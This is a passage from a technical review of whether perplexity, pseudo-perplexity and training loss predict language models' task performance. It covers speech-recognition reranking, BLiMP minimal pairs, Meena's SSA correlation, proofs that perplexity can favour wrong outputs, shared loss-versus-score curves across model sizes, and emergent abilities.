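Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning*, provide one of the few direct comparisons of perplexity, pseudo-perplexity and performance on a task. They trained three small models with the same number of parameters: a left-to-right model, a masked model like BERT, and a "text autoencoder". The autoencoder predicted every token from all the others in a single run, without needing a separate masked copy of the text for each token.

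The task was to improve a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. The recogniser proposed 50 possible transcripts for each recording, and the researchers chose the one with the best combined score from the recogniser and the language model. The word error rate, which is the percentage of words wrong in the chosen transcripts, was 4.11% without any of the three language models. The table gives results on the clean development recordings.

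| Model | Mean (pseudo-)perplexity | Median (pseudo-)perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 341.5 | 70.80 | 3.82 |
| Masked | 76.49 | 11.93 | 3.73 |
| Text autoencoder | 293.4 | 11.69 | 3.67 |

The masked model's mean score was less than a quarter of the left-to-right model's, but its error rate was only 0.09 points lower, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the scores alone. The autoencoder had the lowest error rate of the three, although its mean score was nearly as high as the left-to-right model's. On the test recordings, its mean was higher than the left-to-right model's (590.0 against 495.5), but its error rate was still lower (3.97 against 4.05). Shin and colleagues found that the autoencoder had very high pseudo-perplexity on short sentences, which raises the mean.

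The medians put the three models in the right order on the development recordings, but with three models and such small differences in error rate, this could easily be chance. On the test recordings, the masked model and the autoencoder tied.

Pseudo-perplexity can be useful for choosing among transcripts, even though it is not a perplexity, because the task depends only on the order of one model's own scores and does not require a true probability. Salazar and colleagues also found that encoders did better than GPT-2 at this task. On the clean test recordings, with a different recogniser, the error rate was 5.64 with the smaller GPT-2 model, 5.41 with BERT and 5.25 with RoBERTa. They attribute the encoders' advantage to the lack of a left-to-right bias. GPT-2's scores favoured common word sequences over rarer ones that matched the recording better.

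### Does pseudo-perplexity predict performance among encoders?

Comparing encoders with each other removes the difference in direction, and the evidence is then more favourable. Salazar and colleagues found that pseudo-perplexity per word predicted reranking results. RoBERTa had a lower pseudo-perplexity and a lower error rate than BERT. Further training on the text of the LibriSpeech books also lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity, and its error rate fell from 5.14 to 4.58.

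Gurgurov, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *small Models, BIG Impact*, tested two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, on 30 languages with little available text. They measured pseudo-perplexity on the same sentences translated into each language, and trained the models to classify texts by topic, classify reviews as positive or negative, and recognise names. They then adapted both models to each language with up to a gigabyte of extra text and repeated the measurements. The table shows the rank correlation between pseudo-perplexity and task score across languages. A negative value means that languages with lower pseudo-perplexity tended to have better scores.

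| Task | XLM-R, before | XLM-R, after | mBERT, before | mBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | −0.68 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Positive or negative | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Names | −0.62 | −0.28 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

Before adaptation, the correlations for XLM-R were moderate and those for mBERT were too weak to distinguish from chance. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that pseudo-perplexity is a rough guide to task performance, especially for XLM-R, and that adaptation strengthened the relationship. Most of their Pearson correlations, which use the raw values, did strengthen, but XLM-R's rank correlations all weakened.

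For topic classification with the adapted XLM-R, pseudo-perplexity and topic score have a Pearson correlation of −0.88 but a rank correlation of only −0.20. Tibetan probably accounts for much of this difference. Its pseudo-perplexity was 353, while no other language was above 12.5, and its topic score was by far the lowest. One extreme point can produce a strong Pearson correlation even if the other 29 languages show little pattern.

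These figures compare languages within one model. XLM-R tends to do better in the languages it predicts better, but this doesn't show that an encoder with lower pseudo-perplexity than another is the better encoder. The amount of pretraining text in a language may explain both XLM-R's better predictions and its better performance. The amount of text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with XLM-R's topic scores, stronger than that of pseudo-perplexity.

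Unsupported scripts can also make the score misleadingly low. mBERT's vocabulary does not cover Amharic, so its tokenizer replaces much of the text with an "unknown" token, which the model predicts with high confidence. Its pseudo-perplexity was 10.1 on Amharic, slightly better than the 10.8 on Bulgarian, but its topic scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 17.8 for Amharic and 84.4 for Bulgarian.

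The same study suggests that masked loss and pseudo-perplexity can disagree for a single model. Gurgurov and colleagues adapted the models with several designs of adapter, a small trainable module. The design with the lowest masked loss on held-out web text had a higher pseudo-perplexity than the simplest design (10.6 against 6.5 for XLM-R on languages in its pretraining data), but did slightly better on the tasks. The two measurements used different texts, which may account for some of the disagreement.

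### An apparent reversal on fill-in-the-blank questions

In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 encoders on factual questions with a missing word or name. Some questions came from templates, such as a person's name followed by "(born [blank])", and others were natural sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts. Lower pseudo-perplexity went with higher accuracy on the natural sentences but with lower accuracy on the template questions, where the correlation between pseudo-perplexity and accuracy was 0.83.

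Shaier and colleagues suggest that less certain models may be less likely to repeat the same answer for every question built from a template. The evidence for the reversal is weak. The correlation of 0.83 has a p-value of 0.16, so one at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. It matches the correlation between the averages of the four template datasets, so it compares datasets, not the 16 models. The natural-sentence correlation, about −0.60 with a p-value of 0.20, likewise matches the correlation between the averages of six datasets. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty, and either difference could produce such a pattern.

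The results for individual models are more mixed. On both general-knowledge template datasets, the three most accurate models, BERT-large, BERT-base and DistilBERT, also had the three lowest pseudo-perplexities, as expected. On a template dataset about chemicals, genes and diseases, the most accurate model was PubMedBERT, which was trained only on medical text and had a pseudo-perplexity of 50.2. BERT-large was less accurate, although its pseudo-perplexity was much lower, at 15.0.

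Tokenization may explain the medical result. PubMedBERT's vocabulary probably contains more gene and chemical names as whole tokens, while BERT-large splits them into pieces, which lowers pseudo-perplexity. Because the 16 models do not share a vocabulary, these scores would be a poor basis for ranking them even if the correlations were stronger.

### Ways to score an encoder-decoder

An encoder-decoder writes its output from left to right, so it gives a probability to any output, given the input. The resulting score is a real perplexity, unlike pseudo-perplexity, but it covers only the output and depends on how much of the text the tester puts in the input.

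The simplest way to score a T5-style model is to use its own span-corruption loss. In the eight-sentence language, a perfect model has zero loss when one word is removed, because the other word determines it. When both words are removed, the loss is 3 bits, the same as for a decoder-only model (leaving out the markers). Real span-corruption losses lie between these extremes, since most of the text remains visible but the model has to fill gaps of several words. This score favours models trained with the same settings as the test. It can be used to compare two T5-style models that share those settings and a tokenizer, although the comparison does not establish whether the loss predicts their scores after fine-tuning. GPT-2 cannot be compared with T5 in this way because it was not trained to fill gaps marked like this.

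The tester can also leave the input empty and have the decoder predict the whole text, which makes the calculation the same as for a decoder-only model. However, T5's pretraining doesn't include this task. Its decoder learns to write short fragments separated by markers, with most of the text available from the encoder. A high perplexity on a complete document may therefore mostly reflect an unfamiliar task, so this choice favours decoder-only models.

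A compromise is to give an encoder-decoder model the first part of a text as input and score only the continuation. A decoder-only model can take the same first part as its prompt, so both models predict the same tokens from the same information. Putting a marker after the first part, as though the rest of the document were one missing span, brings the format closer to T5's pretraining. That span would still be far longer than the usual three tokens, so the decoder-only model keeps an advantage. The longer the input is relative to the continuation, the more the score depends on how well the model uses the input and the less on how well it predicts text without it.

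### Fairer comparisons across families

The continuation test follows the general rule that all the models should predict the same target from the same context. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) did this in *surprisal is Not a Theory* with the decoder-only models GPT-2 and Pythia and the encoder-only RoBERTa. They used 3,085 sentences with the final word missing, such as "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", for which earlier researchers had collected people's guesses. To get a next-word probability from RoBERTa, they added a hidden token to the end of each sentence and had the model predict it.

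All three models agreed moderately with the human guesses, and Pythia had the highest rank correlation, at 0.45. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure differs slightly from RoBERTa's training, in which the model sees complete sentences. The test is fair in that the models have the same information, but it removes the right-hand context that an encoder learned to use. A poor result would show that RoBERTa is worse at predicting the next word, but would be weak evidence about how well it classifies finished sentences.

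Minimal pairs make it possible to evaluate models without comparing their surprisals with each other. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ very little, often by a single word. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the better score. Since the test only compares scores from the same model, it does not matter that one model's score is a log probability and another's is a pseudo-log-likelihood. The result is an accuracy, which has the same meaning for every model.

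Salazar and colleagues ran this test on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs covering English grammar:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | 82.6% |
| BERT, base | 84.2% |
| BERT, large | 84.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 86.5% |
| People | 88.6% |

One pair of sentences differs in whether "the pamphlets about Winston Churchill" *have* or *has* resembled some photographs. GPT-2 preferred "has", possibly because the singular "Winston Churchill" comes immediately before the verb. BERT, which could also see the rest of the sentence, correctly preferred "have". But the encoders were consistently worse than GPT-2 on quantifiers such as "every" and "few".

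Results on minimal pairs still depend on the scoring method. Kauf found that they changed with how the pieces of a split word were masked, even on BLiMP, where the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical. Models that see the context on both sides of a word also still have an advantage, which helps in judging a finished sentence but isn't available to a model that is writing one.

The most direct way to compare model families is to fine-tune models from each in the same way and test them on the same tasks. This is informative only if the models are otherwise alike, but most well-known encoders and decoders differ in size, age and training data. Two studies from 2025 removed these differences by training new models of both kinds.

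*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models that have 17 million to 1 billion parameters and share the same training data and nearly the same design. The encoders were better at classification and at retrieving relevant documents, and the decoders were better at generating text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with about 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion. Continuing to train a decoder on the masked objective, or an encoder on the left-to-right one, did not remove these differences. Because each type was better at different tasks, no single score could rank them correctly on all of them.

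*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports on 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Masked pretraining generally gave better results than left-to-right pretraining on tasks that depend on representing a text's meaning, such as classification and retrieval. Left-to-right pretraining followed by masked pretraining did better still. A model trained this way has pretraining losses from two different objectives, so the change in loss when the objective switches does not measure how much the model has learned.

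## What it means for perplexity to predict performance

Comparable perplexity scores show which of two models predicts a text better. The claim that this model will also answer questions or write code better is a separate one, and researchers can mean several different things by it.

### Five claims that share a word

The claims differ in what varies between the scores and what stays fixed. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

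| What varies | What stays fixed | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint within one training run | Data, size, objective | When to stop training |
| Model size | Data, objective | How large a model to train |
| Training data | Size, objective | Which corpus to use |
| Training objective | Size, data | Whether to predict next tokens or hidden ones |
| Text | The model | Which of a model's own answers to trust |

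Loss usually falls and accuracy usually rises during a training run because the model is learning, but a run on one corpus doesn't show how the model would have performed if trained on a different corpus. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities. The paper limits this claim to models pretrained on the same data, but allows their size, architecture, tokenizer and training settings to vary.

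The claim about texts concerns a single model, so it cannot help anyone choose between models. *ReThinker* (2026) describes a system that answers scientific questions and reconsiders which of its candidate answers to give. Correct answers mostly had lower perplexity than wrong ones. The first round of reconsideration raised the number of correct selections from 141 to 148 when the system used perplexity to guide its choices, and lowered it when the system did not.

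### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually report how well loss predicts performance as a correlation. For *n* models with losses $x_i$ and task scores $y_i$, whose averages are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Lower loss and higher accuracy are better, so a loss that predicts accuracy well has a correlation near −1. The Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it measures whether the order agrees and ignores the size of the gaps. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs in which the model with the lower loss also has the higher task score. Guessing would give 50 percent. Pairwise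 accuracy is the easiest of the three to interpret for someone who has to pick a model.

Suppose a laboratory trains three models on corpus A and three on corpus B, and measures all six losses on the same text.

| Corpus | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 50 |
| A | 2.2 | 55 |
| A | 2.0 | 60 |
| B | 2.7 | 56 |
| B | 2.5 | 61 |
| B | 2.3 | 66 |

Within each corpus, accuracy rises 5 points for every 0.2 drop in loss, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −1. Across all six models, the Pearson correlation is about −0.19 and the Spearman correlation about −0.03. The model with the lower loss is more accurate in all six pairs within a corpus but in only two of the nine pairs that compare A with B, or 8 of 15 pairs overall.

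The two sets of models lie on parallel lines of accuracy against loss. At a loss of 2.4, a model trained on A has an accuracy of 50 percent, and a model trained on B would have about 63.5 percent. A laboratory that chose the model with the lowest loss would take the A model with 60 percent accuracy and miss the B model with 66 percent. Reporting only the correlation within each corpus would hide this problem, because loss predicts accuracy perfectly once the corpus is fixed, and that perfect fit would be hidden if only the pooled correlation were reported.

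Pooling tiny and very large models can also make loss look more useful than it is. The tiny models will have high losses and poor scores, so the correlation will be strong even if loss is useless for choosing among the few models anyone would consider.

Noise in the task scores weakens all of these measures. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent will typically score about 1.5 points too high or too low by chance, so the test often cannot rank two models that are a point apart. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models, and that bits per byte on the same tasks gave smoother trends. Where the trend was smooth, the same batch size (the number of examples in each training update) was best for both the task results and the held-out loss. But bits per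 byte is itself a loss, so its agreement with held-out loss is weaker evidence that the model answers more questions correctly.

### Early evidence from speech recognition

Perplexity came from speech recognition, where researchers asked early on whether it predicts anything useful. A traditional recogniser has an acoustic model, which scores how well a transcript fits the sound, and a language model, which scores how likely the transcript is as text. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) traces perplexity to a 1977 paper by Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker, who proposed it as a measure of how difficult a speech task is.

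Language models in the 1990s were mostly n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word from the one or two words before it. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, from Language Log, describes an experiment that changed only the language model in a speech recogniser. Using two preceding words instead of one lowered perplexity from 110 to 58 and the word error rate from 7.4 to 5.1 percent.

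Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld reported a correlation between perplexity and word error rate in 1998. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, wrote that recent research had found the correlation weaker than previously thought. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, noted that the correlation was good among simple n-gram models but poor when the comparison included more complicated models. They proposed a measure based on the difference between the score of the word that occurred and the highest score the model gave any word in that context. A recogniser has to choose between words, so this difference is more relevant to its performance than the probability of one word alone.

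Klakow and Peters studied the question systematically in 2002 and found an approximately straight line when they plotted the logarithm of the error rate (WER) against the logarithm of perplexity (PPL):

$$\log(\text{WER}) = \alpha \log(\text{PPL}) + \beta$$

This is a power law, so halving perplexity multiplies the error rate by $2^{-\alpha}$. The two n-gram models above would give an α of about 0.58, so halving perplexity would remove about a third of the errors. Because the constant β depends on the recogniser and the recordings, the formula can compare language models within one system but cannot predict an error rate from perplexity alone.

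Zeineldeen and colleagues repeated the test with modern recognisers, which learn much more from the recordings. They fitted one line to the models with low perplexity and another to the rest.

| Test | Perplexity range | α | Errors removed by halving perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | Below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| English audiobooks | Above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Spanish speech | Below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
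| Spanish speech | Above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

Lower perplexity still came with fewer errors, but the effect was small in Spanish. The researchers suggest this is because the Spanish language models were trained on only about six times as much text as the recogniser's training transcripts contained, compared with 80 times for English, so the extra text could add less.

A recogniser with a decoder also learns its own language model from the transcripts. In one such system, differences in the separate language model's perplexity above about 100 made almost no difference to the error rate. The recogniser's internal language model had a perplexity of 110, so a separate model that predicted worse than that had little to add. When Zeineldeen and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the internal model's score, α in the low-perplexity range rose from about 0.2 to 0.29. How much a better language model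 helps therefore depends on what the rest of the system can already predict.

### Google's Meena chatbot

The early result most favourable to perplexity came from Meena, a Google chatbot. Meena is an encoder-decoder with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports the perplexity on held-out replies of many versions that differed in depth, architecture and length of training.

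People then judged whether each of the chatbot's responses made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, because it would fit many other remarks. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of responses judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. A simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35 percent, and people chatting with each other scored 86 percent.

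A linear fit on perplexity explained 93 percent of the variation in SSA when the judges chatted freely, and 94 percent on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. These figures are squared Pearson correlations, so the correlations were about −0.96 and −0.97. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72 percent. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity further might raise SSA to 86 percent, but wrote that it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

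All the versions learned from the same conversations, so the result is not evidence about how to choose training data. The task was also unusually close to the training objective, since the model had learned to predict what people say next in a conversation and the judges rated its replies. The fixed openings did not include arithmetic or questions that needed deeper knowledge.

Two changes to how replies were produced raised the model's SSA from 72 to 79 percent without altering the trained model. The first drew each word from only the 40 most probable candidates, with slightly more randomness, and the second removed replies that repeated earlier ones. This 7-point gain, with no change in the model's perplexity, is large next to the 14 points that had separated the best version from people.

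Meena also shows that a model's most probable text is not always its best. When the researchers asked it why it liked the ocean and searched directly for probable text, the highest-scoring replies included "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced much less probable replies about snorkelling and marine biology. The researchers usually sampled 20 replies and kept the most probable one. Sampling 400 gave them more chances to find a highly probable reply, but the replies they kept made sense less often.

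### Why lower loss should bring better performance

The case for expecting lower loss to bring better performance rests on four premises:

1. Answering is a kind of prediction.
2. The text used to measure loss contains what the task needs.
3. The improvement in loss falls on tokens that matter to the task.
4. The task comes from the same distribution, or mix of material, as the text on which the model learned to predict.

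Meena came close to meeting all four, but other models and tasks often do not.

#### Answering as prediction

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, which makes answering a kind of prediction. But the answer depends only on how the options rank by probability, and loss can fall without changing that ranking.

Zeineldeen and colleagues varied the temperature of a language model, which changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens but not their order. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A value above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a value below 1 exaggerates their differences. Across seven temperatures, perplexity on English audiobooks ranged from 34.1 to 135.1, but the word error rate stayed between 3.71 and 3.87 percent when the researchers readjusted the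 language model's weight for each temperature. The lowest error rate did not come from the temperature with the lowest perplexity. In another test, treating a line break as the end-of-sentence marker cut the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, from 355.5 to 167.4, but the error rate remained 4.42 percent.

How well perplexity predicts accuracy also varies by task. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed models from two families by approximating their internal matrices with smaller ones, then compared the compressed models' perplexity with their accuracy. The correlation had a strength of 0.77 on HellaSwag but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Xu attributes the difference partly to scoring, because perplexity predicted accuracy better on tasks that score a whole sequence of text than on tasks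 that score a single token.

#### What the test text contains

A model can have a low loss on web pages and know little chemistry if the pages contain little chemistry. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on general text against their loss on the correct answers to nine sets of questions. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer barely moved the curve, but changing the pretraining data moved it substantially, as in the example of corpora A and B. Loss on general text is therefore a better guide to question answering among models trained on the same data.

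Lourie and colleagues' result concerns the probability of the correct answer, not accuracy. One of their models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, although the curve fitted its loss on those questions just as well. Their claim that models of equal perplexity have equal capabilities goes further than this evidence.

#### Where the improvement falls

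Because loss is an average, a model can get the one token that matters wrong in a long text and still have a low loss. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that such mistakes must exist for a large class of models. In their copying task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to write the same string.

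The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, and the numbers it uses to represent a token's position stay within a fixed limit however long the text is. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), this is true of the common sinusoidal and rotary methods but not of some others.
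- The model always writes the most probable symbol.
- No probability falls below some tiny positive number, so no surprisal is infinite.
- There is an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where γ is less than one half.

Under these conditions, for every large enough length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though its loss on that string is at most slightly above $-\ln(1-\gamma)$. If the model is certain of every bit in the string it can copy, its loss on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

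The proof takes the string the model copies correctly and flips one bit. The 2025 paper showed that a model of this kind gives nearly the same output for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. One bit is a tiny share of a long string, so the model still writes out the original and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit has a high surprisal but adds little to the average over the whole string.

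Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit it writes. On the altered string, 999 bits have a surprisal of 0.001 nats each and the flipped bit has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, so the average loss is 0.0079 nats and the perplexity is 1.008. A model that copied the altered string perfectly, with a probability of 0.9 for each bit, would have a perplexity of 1.11. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would select the one that made the mistake.

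Veličković and colleagues observed the same effect in a small model trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, an openly available Google language model. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The pattern was noisier for Gemma, which sometimes ended its answer too early.

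The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how often a user would encounter one. It also counts a copy with one wrong bit as a failure. If a tester instead measured the share of correct bits, the model would score 99.9 percent on the altered string, and the low perplexity would be a fair summary of its performance. The result matters most for tasks where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, such as copying an account number.

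#### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging is only part of the problem, because perplexity can also choose the wrong model when each question has a single one-token answer. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, its confidence. Its loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Many combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same loss. On a graph, the line joining them is called an iso-perplexity curve. The models below show how a comparison can go wrong.

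| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.714 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 1.65 |

Model 1 is no more accurate than a coin toss, but it has a lower perplexity than model 2, which is right 70 percent of the time. Model 2's wrong answers raise its perplexity sharply because each leaves only 10 percent probability for the right answer. At that confidence, model 2 would need an accuracy of 72.3 percent to match model 1's perplexity. The required accuracy rises towards 100 percent as confidence does. Models 3 and 4 show the opposite error, in which a less accurate model has a lower perplexity because it is more confident.

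The cause in both cases is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If every model in this simple setting were right exactly as often as its confidence implied, the more accurate model would always have the lower loss. Perplexity depends partly on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This match is useful, but accuracy scores don't measure it.

#### The same distribution

Confidence becomes a bigger problem when the test differs from the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to classify strings of up to 16 bits by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then measured loss and accuracy on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

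On the short strings, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On the long strings it was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the highest perplexities on them and was also one of the most confident. These results come from checkpoints of one model on one artificial task, but perplexity should predict accuracy best in a comparison like this, where the data, model size and objective are the same.

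Developers also usually change a model after measuring its loss and before using it. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compares language models that had very different perplexities after pretraining. These perplexities closely tracked the models' perplexities on the text of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, so what the models had learned carried over to the task text. After full fine-tuning on the tasks, the differences between the models largely disappeared.

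Further pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after training both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model's parameters becoming more sensitive to any later change as pretraining continues.

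## Models that differ in size or length of training

The strongest evidence that loss predicts performance comes from models that share a training corpus and tokenizer and differ only in number of parameters or length of training. Among such models, those with equal loss usually do about equally well on later tasks, whatever their size. This pattern is not enough to predict what score a larger model will reach, and attempts to predict that score have been much less reliable.

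### One curve for several sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on six English tasks and six similar Chinese ones by prompting, without fine-tuning.

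For each task, the researchers plotted the checkpoints' scores against their training loss, and the points from all three models fell on a single curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, checkpoints of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When they plotted the scores against the amount of computation used in training, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks.

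The table gives the correlations between loss and score for the English tasks. The Chinese tasks followed the same pattern.

| Task | What the model has to do | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Answer questions about a passage | −0.977 | −0.963 |
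| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| MMLU | Answer school and professional exam questions | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematical word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |

The overlap between sizes is more informative than these correlations, since loss and scores both improve as any model trains. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens of text, so that each point came from a separate run. These points largely fell on common curves.

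Du and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in models that other groups had trained. Pythia models of different sizes shared one curve on all six tasks. For Meta's LLaMA family, they had to read the losses and scores off published graphs. Most of those points also lay on one curve, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the graphs caused this. All of these models are Transformers with similar designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that architecture made little difference in experiments that included Mamba, which is not a Transformer, but they measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy.

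*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) found that models of different sizes had nearly the same average accuracy when they had the same perplexity on held-out text. The paper studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. It tested them on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two worked examples in each prompt. Smaller models generally did better for a given amount of computation, while larger models did better for a given number of training tokens.

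Xia and colleagues also tracked the perplexity of individual tokens during training, and their results suggest why the curves overlap. Predictions of prepositions, punctuation and similar tokens stopped improving early. Larger models had also finished learning most of the tokens that a small model had finished learning, and they went on to improve on others. If models learn roughly the same things in the same order, the average loss indicates how far a model has progressed.

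Models with equal perplexity still differ. The same researchers generated text from words to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned much higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The texts were grammatical but strange. In one story, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. Larger models had higher perplexity on these texts, the reverse of the usual trend, and the models' perplexities on them were less closely related to their perplexities on ordinary text.

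The models in the 2022 and 2024 studies are far weaker than those of late 2026, but newer work has found the same pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares runs that differ in model size and in the strategy for expanding the training data. All the runs fall on a single curve in a plot of average accuracy on five tasks against bits per byte on held-out text.

### Why a smooth loss can give a sudden rise in score

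On four of Du and colleagues' tasks, accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell to a threshold. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options, until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. It then climbed steadily. The threshold was nearly the same for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and for the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy on six "breakthrough" tasks rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. The two perplexity thresholds are similar, but they come from different texts and tokenizers, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

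Researchers call a skill that seems to appear suddenly in this way an emergent ability. One explanation is that the jump comes from how the tester marks answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the tester counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. The table also gives the surprisal of a correct token with probability *q*.

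| Probability of getting each token right | Surprisal per token (nats) | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the score, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 takes the score from 0.03 to 0.35. In the last column alone, an ability seems to appear abruptly, although surprisal falls smoothly throughout. The rise would be less steep if errors tended to occur together, as they often do when one early mistake leads to others. Mathematical word problems are similar because the model writes out several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

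This explanation does not cover multiple-choice questions, where only the ranking of the options matters. Xia and colleagues compared the perplexity of the right and wrong options during training. Both fell together at first, and accuracy improved when they began to separate. For example, suppose the surprisal of the right option falls from 12 nats to 9 and that of the best wrong option falls from 11 to 8. The model now gives both options a much higher probability but still chooses the wrong one. If their surprisals then fall to 7.0 and 7.5, the model chooses the right one.

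Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear under smoother measures. Du and colleagues tested this on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

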